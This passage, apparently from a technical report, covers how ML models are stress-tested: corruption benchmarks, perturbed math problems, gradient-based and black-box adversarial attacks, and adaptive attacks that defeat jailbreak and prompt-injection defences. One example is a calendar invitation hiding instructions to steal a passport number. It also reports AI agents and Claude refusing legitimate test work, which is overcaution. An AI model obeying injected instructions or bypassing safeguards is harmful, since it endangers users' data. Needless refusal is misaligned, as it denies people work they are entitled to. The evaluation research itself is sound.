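The mean corruption error averages a model's errors across conditions. That suits a car that will be driven in all kinds of weather, but it can hide poor performance in one condition. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for a blur resembling frosted glass. The average also gives each corruption equal weight, although most drivers encounter fog more often than frosted glass.

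Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to say so if they do. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a model against other types. A model trained on all 15 corruptions could therefore score well on the benchmark and still fail on corruptions it doesn't include.

### Tests for when nobody knows the right answer

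ImageNet-C can reuse the original labels because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after snow is added. For many inputs, testers have no label to reuse. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, lets them test such inputs by checking a relation between outputs. For example, testers may not know the shortest distance from A to B, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must be equally long. If a route planner gives two different distances, at least one is wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers of machine learning systems commonly derive their expectations from changes to the input in this way.

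Hendrycks and Dietterich used the idea in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's predicted label changes. Computing it requires no labels, but it assumes that moving a picture by a pixel doesn't change what it shows.

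CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applies similar checks to language models. It has three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. For a model that classifies hotel reviews as positive or negative, they might look like this:

| Type of test | What the tester expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right answer on very simple cases | "The room was lovely" is positive |
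| Invariance | The same output after a harmless change | Replacing "Leeds" with "Lyon" leaves the result unchanged |
| Directional expectation | A change of output in a known direction | Adding "The bathroom was filthy" makes the result more negative |

A team responsible for a commercial model found new bugs with CheckList, even though the model had already been tested extensively. In a second study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who did not and found almost three times as many bugs.

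Passing a relation test doesn't prove that the answers are right. A model that calls every review negative would pass every invariance test, which is why CheckList also includes simple cases with known answers. The relation must also be true. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a prostate cancer patient will survive ten years after treatment. Nobody knows the answer for a new patient, but doctors expect that a later cancer stage will not raise the predicted chance of survival if everything else about the patient stays the same. Two types of model trained on the same data broke this rule in different ways. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians to find out which other features should push the prediction in one direction, and built those rules into the training of one type of model,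 which then followed them without losing accuracy.

### Rewriting mathematics problems

A language model may also have seen the test before. GSM8K, a widely used set of about 8,500 school word problems, is public, so a high score on it may partly reflect memory. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple responded by turning 100 of its problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. *LPDS* (2026) explains that each template also contains constraints and a step-by-step solution, so testers can work out the new answer when the numbers change. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems, called GSM-Symbolic. The team found that scores fell across 25 models and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

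Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found weaker evidence. The 50 versions of a problem should not count as 50 separate problems, and in a statistical analysis that allowed for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. Allowing for number size removed the effect in four of the eight models. One of the other four, phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Długosz and colleagues found just two models for which patterns learned from training data were the only explanation they could find. All 20 were small open models, so these results don't show how leading models would do.

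Adding irrelevant text had a larger effect, cutting accuracy by up to 65% in the original study, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). For example, if Mia picks 40 plums on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's plums are small, she still has 70 plums, but a model may subtract five. The extra clause also makes the problem longer and adds a number, and either could cause errors by itself. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore compares such clauses with filler of the same length that contains the same number in a harmless role. Any remaining gap in accuracy must come from how the model interprets the clause. Padding problems with number-free text changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so length alone had little effect.

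Newer models are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that performance collapsed with irrelevant context only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Developers can also make such a test easier to pass by training models on distracting text.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reverse the order of the words or write the problem in a zigzag across a grid, while others alternate its words with those of a second problem. The prompt always explains how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well on most of the altered versions.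 Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of them, which lowers its score but is not evidence that it couldn't do the mathematics. Five open models did much worse, losing up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the alterations and up to 100% on some.

Undoing each change to a problem is extra work, although Golikov and colleagues maintain that the difficulty stays the same because a person with pen and paper could do it easily. They also counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong, so some of the loss may come from long decoding. To separate decoding from reasoning, they gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the leading models held up better.

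### Did Apple's puzzles show a limit of reasoning?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, with a program checking every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river under rules about who may be together.

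Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles. Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they mostly had plenty of their token budget left. Giving the models the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

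*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the test was at fault. One of its objections was plainly right. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models down for not solving impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. Their main result still held, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

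Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves exceed the models' output limits. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. But by Lawsen's estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the moves for about 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen suggested that the models stop early because they treat the list as too long. This doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues found with eight disks, which began around move 40 of 255.

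Another possibility is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves in a row 73% of the time, 255 moves only 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues answer that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature 0, but a model can still make mistakes at that setting. The river puzzle is better evidence against this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong after about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large river puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare online.

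The experiments are good evidence that these models, all from early 2025, could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing. They are weaker evidence about the models' peak performance, because Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, a choice they compare to a teacher banning software from an exam to test understanding. Someone who wants the puzzle solved would let the model write and run a program, and Lawsen's small trial suggests this would have worked for the Tower of Hanoi. But that program is widely known, so a model may be able to write it from memory alone.

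### What makes a difficult scenario realistic?

Puzzles give testers exact control, but the results may not carry over to deployment. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, describe this problem for models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand. Testers usually add random noise to past readings or delete some of them, but real failures have more structure. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, heating demand reached a record, power plants froze and groups of sensors failed together. Adding noise to each reading independently cannot reproduce that chain of events.

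Zhao and colleagues propose that testers define each scenario as an explicit operation on real or simulated data, with settings that they publish alongside the score. A test might impose a three-day cold spell of a given severity and make a fifth of the sensors fail on the second day. The settings have to meet four requirements:

- An expert in the field can recognise what each one means, which rules out perturbations chosen by optimisation.
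- Testers can combine them, for example to pair a surge in demand with failing sensors.
- They describe a mechanism, including what triggers the failure and how it spreads, and not just how often it happens.
- Turning one up makes the test harder in a predictable way.

One objection is that an invented storm is less realistic than a recorded one. Zhao and colleagues reply that realism depends on whether a scenario has the right structure, and that recorded disasters are too few to test a model thoroughly. Records are indeed scarce, but testers still need them, because they can judge an invented storm's structure only by comparing it with real storms. The proposal includes no experiments, and no one has yet shown that tests with invented scenarios predict failures better than noise does.

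### When the change alters the right answer

A realistic scenario also needs the right target. A sensor failure during the storm doesn't change the actual demand for electricity, so the target stays the same, but colder weather raises demand, so the target has to change. Leest and colleagues show how easily testers can confuse the two, using a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening suddenly drops, customers may really be listening less, and more of them will cancel. Or a fault may have prevented the system from matching some customers to their listening records, in which case their plans are unchanged.

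Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without the new labels. A method that assumes customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the records were at fault. A method that assumes the right answers have stayed the same was off by 0.05 when the records were at fault, but by 0.41 when customers had changed. In each case, the method with the wrong assumption gave a worse estimate than assuming that the score had not changed.

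For artificial problems, testers can avoid much of this trouble by generating the answer together with the question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses a generator that records the full calculation for every problem, so a program can check both the answer and the steps. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 and longer problems don't involve larger numbers. When testers alter existing problems, they can check that the change is reversible. Golikov and colleagues wrote programs to restore the original text from each altered version. They also found that reversing mathematical notation could create a backspace command, which would silently delete a character, so they added spaces to prevent it.

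These checks don't show whether the wording is clear. If "small" plums became "rotten" plums in Mia's problem, some people would subtract them and others would not. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* reports problems on which one model failed in the same way with three methods, and suggests giving those problems to people to see whether the model or the question is at fault.

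## How do testers search for the input that makes a model fail?

In an adversarial test, testers use the model's responses to choose how to change an input. This can uncover failures that almost never appear when testers choose the change in advance, such as adding fog to a picture or putting new numbers in a word problem. Researchers have worked out the search in mathematical detail for image classifiers. It is less systematic for language models, where people and other language models do much of the searching.

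### Changes too small to notice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made a deep neural network mislabel the image. They could also choose which wrong label the network gave, and they altered one series of photographs so that AlexNet labeled them all "ostrich".

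One experiment compared changes found by searching with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The changes found by searching, typically about 0.06 per pixel, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits barely readable, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

### The attack as a maximisation problem

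Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the search into a form that most later work uses. For a picture x with the right label y, the attacker tries to

- maximise L(x + δ, y) over every perturbation δ whose size is at most ε.

L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce and the attacker tries to raise. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label gives no sign of progress until it changes. The loss rises gradually as the model assigns less probability to the right answer, so a program can use it to guide the search.

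The result also depends on how testers measure size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe two common measures:

- The maximum change is the largest change to any single value in the picture. A limit of 0.05 lets the attacker alter every value, but none by more than 0.05.
- The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

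For example, changing 1,000 values by 0.05 each gives a maximum change of 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Changing one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both measures. A maximum-change limit of 0.05 therefore allows only the first, and a Euclidean limit of 0.5 allows only the second. Neither measure matches human vision well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice, can be a large change on both.

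### Why random changes miss the worst case

A simple model shows why testers need to search. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.05. To lower the total as much as possible, she lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the full 0.05. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5.

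If a tester raises or lowers each input at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. Suppose a picture's score is 0.1. The worst perturbation easily changes the label, but a random one succeeds only if at least 600 of the 1,000 changes go in the harmful direction, which has about a one in seven billion chance. A tester who tried a million random perturbations would almost certainly see no failures.

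The worst shift grows in proportion to n, the number of input values, while the typical random shift grows in proportion to √n, so the gap widens as pictures get larger. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the worst shift is about 390 times the typical random one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a real linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They suggested that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them to behave in fairly linear ways. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against a strict version of this idea. Between a picture and its adversarial version, the deep networks it examined passed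 through many different linear pieces instead of staying on one. The example still explains why random testing misses worst cases, but it does not fully describe deep networks.

### From one step to many

In the linear example, the weights tell the attacker which way to move each input. In a deep network, the gradient plays this part. It is a list of numbers, one for each value in the picture, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the gradient is g, then for small changes

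- L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under a maximum-change limit, the attacker can choose each δ separately. Each term is largest when δ has the same sign as its g and is as big as the limit allows. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

- altered picture = x + ε × sign(g)

If three pixels have gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and each can change by at most 0.05, the attacker raises the first and third by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.04. The method needs only one gradient calculation, and for a linear model it finds the worst case exactly. Under a Euclidean limit, the best change is instead proportional to the gradient.

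In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step can go badly wrong. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and checks the direction before each:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size in the direction that raises the loss.
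4. Project the result, which means moving any value that has gone past the limit back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 and a step size of 2 for colour pictures with values from 0 to 255. A value that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection puts it back to 108. The step size matters because 20 steps of 0.1 could move a value by only 2, a quarter of the limit, while very large steps could keep jumping from one end of the allowed range to the other.

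A classifier trained to resist attacks correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, to 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and to 45.8% under 20 steps. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the classifier's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

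More restarts help in the same way. A similarly trained MNIST classifier gave these results with a maximum change of 0.3:

| Attack | Starting points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | – | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

For a few pictures, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. Runs on the same picture ended at different altered versions, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better.

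### Finding the smallest change

Projected gradient descent shows how many inputs survive at a chosen limit. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. Their method minimises

- size of δ + c × f(x + δ)

The function f measures how far the model is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants. It uses the raw scores that the network calculates for each label before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants "speed limit 50", which has a raw score of 4, while "stop" has the highest score, 7. Then f is 3, and it falls to zero once the score for "speed limit 50" equals the highest score among the other labels.

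The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the model fail. If c is too small, the picture barely changes and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner try one value, raise it after a failure or lower it after a success, and repeat. They also start the search from several points near the original picture, since one run can get stuck.

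They compared seven versions of f. The best version found changes about a third as large as the worst did, so a poor formula alone could make a model look about three times harder to fool. They also rounded the altered pixels to whole brightness levels, because an attacker who has to save the picture as a file can't avoid that rounding. Some of their changes were so small that rounding could undo them.

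### Attacks that see only the outputs

These methods are all white-box attacks, because calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. Many real attackers have only black-box access. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use, and three types work without the target's gradient.

If the model reports a score for each label, a program can change the input and keep each change that shrinks the right label's lead. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this with coloured squares. The program first covers the picture with faint vertical stripes, then shifts the colour of one randomly placed square at a time, using progressively smaller squares. With a maximum change of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per picture, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every ImageNet photograph in the test that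 the network had first classified correctly, using an average of 73 queries. A version that changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with independent signs, needed an average of 401. For another network, VGG-16, the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

If the model reports only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the output, so testers need a different kind of search. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as random static. It takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels until it is very close to the original. On ResNet-50 it found changes about as small as those of the gradient attacks, but it took about 1.2 million predictions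 per picture, compared with 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The sticker attacker's 10,000 queries were too few for the full search, but she might not need it. In one example from Brendel and colleagues, the altered picture already looked like the original to a person after about 10,000 queries. Later work has also reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions of change without finding exactly where either crosses the boundary. If only one direction fools the model at a given distance, that direction is better, and the program can move on.

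A third option is for the attacker to train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it with gradients, and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that such examples often transfer, though unevenly. Examples made for one MNIST network caused a second network to misclassify 20.3% of digits, while stronger random noise caused no errors.

An attack that uses less information about the model sometimes does better. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST model, trained with a limit on the largest change to any pixel, also stayed quite accurate under fairly large Euclidean limits. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it again with a Euclidean limit of 2. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 79.6% with one starting point and 59.8% with a hundred, but the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 16.7%. The gradients were a poor guide to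 this model's weaknesses, so following them made the search less effective.

### Combining attacks

Since different attacks fail on different inputs, testers can run several and count an input as safe only if none of them makes the model fail. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly. One attack fools it on pictures 1, 2 and 3, leaving 70% correct, and another fools it on pictures 3 and 4, leaving 80%. Together they fool it on pictures 1 to 4, so its robust accuracy is at most 60%. Averaging the two scores would give 75%, which is too high because the first attack alone reduces accuracy to 70%.

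*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that a tester can't weaken the test by choosing bad settings.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the search has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the best picture so far. One version uses the ordinary training loss. This can fail on a very confident model, because when the probability of the right label is almost exactly 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero. The other version uses a ratio of differences between raw scores that doesn't change when a model multiplies all its scores by a thousand. The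 third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and the fourth is the Square Attack.

Results for three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack show why the combination is useful. The models are from Mądry and colleagues, Kim and Wang, and Xiao and colleagues.

| Accuracy left after | Mądry | Kim and Wang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 91.51% | 79.28% |
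| Gradient steps, ordinary loss | 44.75% | 56.64% | 39.99% |
| Gradient steps, score-ratio loss | 44.28% | 35.93% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 35.41% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 61.30% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 34.22% | 18.50% |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same accuracy, which fits the conjecture that gradient attacks would find little more. On the third, FAB never fooled the model, while the Square Attack removed most of its accuracy. On the last two models, combining the attacks lowers accuracy only one or two points further than the best single attack does, but a tester could not have known beforehand which attack would be best. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that had no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was over ten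 points.

### What evaluations use now

The fast gradient sign method and the original Carlini–Wagner attack are now mainly of historical interest. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews the field and treats AutoAttack and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of attacks, as the established tests for image classifiers. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum, and researchers have since found stronger attacks. Talluri cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

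A fixed suite also doesn't show how a model handles kinds of change the suite leaves out. Talluri describes another study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 gradient-based attacks, giving each the same number of model calls. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved, across all sizes of change to the input. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD (the self-adjusting method in AutoAttack) consistently did best. But the software mattered as much as the method, so two teams could run the same attack on the same model and get very different results. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one programming library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number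 of restarts and the choice of loss.

### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, from 100 to 101, but can't make a similarly small change to a word like "refund". A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how changing those numbers would affect the output. The changed numbers usually don't match any real token, so the attacker has to switch to a different token, for which the gradient's prediction may be wrong. The attacker can't try every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

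Limits on the size of a change also work badly for text. Testers can't assume that a small change leaves the right answer the same, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Even a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. In tests of safeguards, attackers can usually write whatever they like, so there is no original text to stay close to.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on a classifier. A program can compare two labels, but deciding whether a long reply really gives forbidden help takes judgment. Testers often leave that judgment to another language model, but a search that keeps whatever the judge scores highest will tend to find replies that the judge mistakes for failures. Since the target's replies vary from run to run, an attack that worked once may not work again.

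### Red teaming by programs, people and agents

In a common form of automated red teaming, one language model writes a message to the target, a judge scores the reply, and the first model uses the score to write a better message. This resembles the Square Attack, but it varies whole sentences instead of coloured squares. Talluri reports success rates of 60–80% for one such method after about 20 queries, and 70–85% for a version that follows several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Attackers who have the model's parameters can also use gradients to help choose tokens.

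Human red teamers make far fewer attempts than automated searches, but they can recognise an unexpected weakness and think of a kind of attack that nobody has programmed. The two approaches work well together. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, for example, experts automated an attack they had found.

By 2026, AI agents were also taking over some of the human testers' work. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes agents that take a goal in plain language, choose and run attacks, score the replies and organise the findings. Using an agent from the security firm Dreadnode, one operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks pursued 68 harmful or biased goals, and 85% succeeded. Testers previously had to set up much of this by hand, so the clearest gain is speed.

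The 85% success rate is weak evidence of how leading models would do, because Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025. The rate is also an average over attacks, and two types of attack reportedly succeeded every time. If an attacker could use those two, the model's robustness on the goals they covered would be zero, not 15%. Scoring errors could instead have made the 85% too high, since the same model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

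Agents also sometimes refuse to write an attack because they judge the tester's request harmful. If testers overlook these refusals, they may conclude that the target resisted attacks that never took place. Dreadnode's team chose Kimi 2.5 partly because more cautious models refuse work in sensitive areas. The team has not formally compared its agent with human experts, but one of the developers told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long, subtle attacks, at manipulation that depends on context, and on new kinds of system.

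Agents that attack the code of published defences also do worse on real code than on exercises. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Carlini and colleagues in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified, competition-style tasks but only 13% of tasks with real code. A stronger language model did worse on the exercises (54%) but better on the real code (21%). These percentages are probably out of date, as agents have improved a great deal since, but the change in ranking is a reason to test attacking agents on real defences before relying on their results.

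## When does surviving an attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack shows only that one search found no change that fools the model. Testers report robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model still gets right after the strongest attack they tried on each. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, which is the share the model gets right under every allowed change and may be much lower. Testers can get a lower bound by counting only the inputs for which they can prove that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer.

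Suppose the road-sign classifier labels 970 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Attacks fool it on 420 of these, and a proof rules out successful attacks on another 310. The other 240 are undecided, because nobody has found a change that fools the classifier on them or shown that none exists. The classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore between 31% and 55%.

### How a defence can hide a weakness

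Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make this gradient useless to the attack without making the model harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, suppose developers round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough such changes can still produce a wrong label.

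*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence by Xiao and colleagues that masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes nearly useless. This helps explain why, in Croce and Hein's tests, the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the defended model's accuracy much further than the gradient attacks did.

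That result is one of several warning signs of masking:

- An attack that uses less information about the model does better than one that uses more.
- Random changes fool the model on inputs where the gradient attack fails.
- Adversarial examples made for an undefended model work better than those made for the defended model itself.
- Accuracy stays high even when the attack may change pixels without limit. Such an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the search is faulty.

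Testers can often repair the attack. For the rounding step, they can calculate the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged, then check the result on the real defence. If a defence adds randomness, they can average the gradient over many runs.

Searches for attacks on language models can also lack the feedback they need to improve. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The researchers tested it with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the researchers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness. An attacker who sees only ordinary replies may also not know whether a hidden instruction worked, so *Composable Trust for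 Language Models* (2026) gives the attacking model a second model to judge each reply.

### Thirteen image defences in 2020

Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no researchers who proposed image defences tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the defences had become robust as well, the team chose thirteen from recent leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They broke all thirteen, reducing accuracy well below the original claims, and found that most added no robustness.

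Some of the original tests had failed because researchers reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others had failed because the attack was given a poor objective. For example, if a defence both labels pictures and flags suspicious ones, an attack might maximise the sum of a "wrong label" score and a "not flagged" score. The highest total may belong to a picture that the classifier badly mislabels but the detector catches, in which case the attack fails even if the search finds the maximum.

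Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard suite such as AutoAttack can catch many weak defences, but someone still has to study how a new defence works.

### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

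Language-model researchers then repeated much of this history. Many tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran general-purpose searches with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four kinds of search: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and an online red-teaming contest with over 500 participants. The reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding successful ones, while the evolutionary search used a language model to vary the best attempts so far. For each defence, the team chose the search they thought most likely to succeed.

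| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
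| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Knowing the defence raised the search's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the results. The attack success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69%, but this compares a large group's combined efforts with a single program. The team also found detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

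*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 after training it to resist such attacks. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. In one scenario, the attacker tried to steal a passport number by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. One search found wording that succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations, while another, which adds random tokens, never succeeded. The 18% and 94.6% come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much the old attacks understated the risk. Still, a team that had used only the old attacks, or only random tokens, would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

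Shi and colleagues argue that testers should use adaptive attacks because a real attacker who knows about a defence will work around it, often cheaply. Building a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost them under $10. But they also recommend keeping older attacks. Attacks developed on the undefended model did better than adaptive ones in 8 of the 24 combinations they tested of eight added defences and three search methods. They suspect this was due to an effect like gradient masking.

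### Which later defences have held up?

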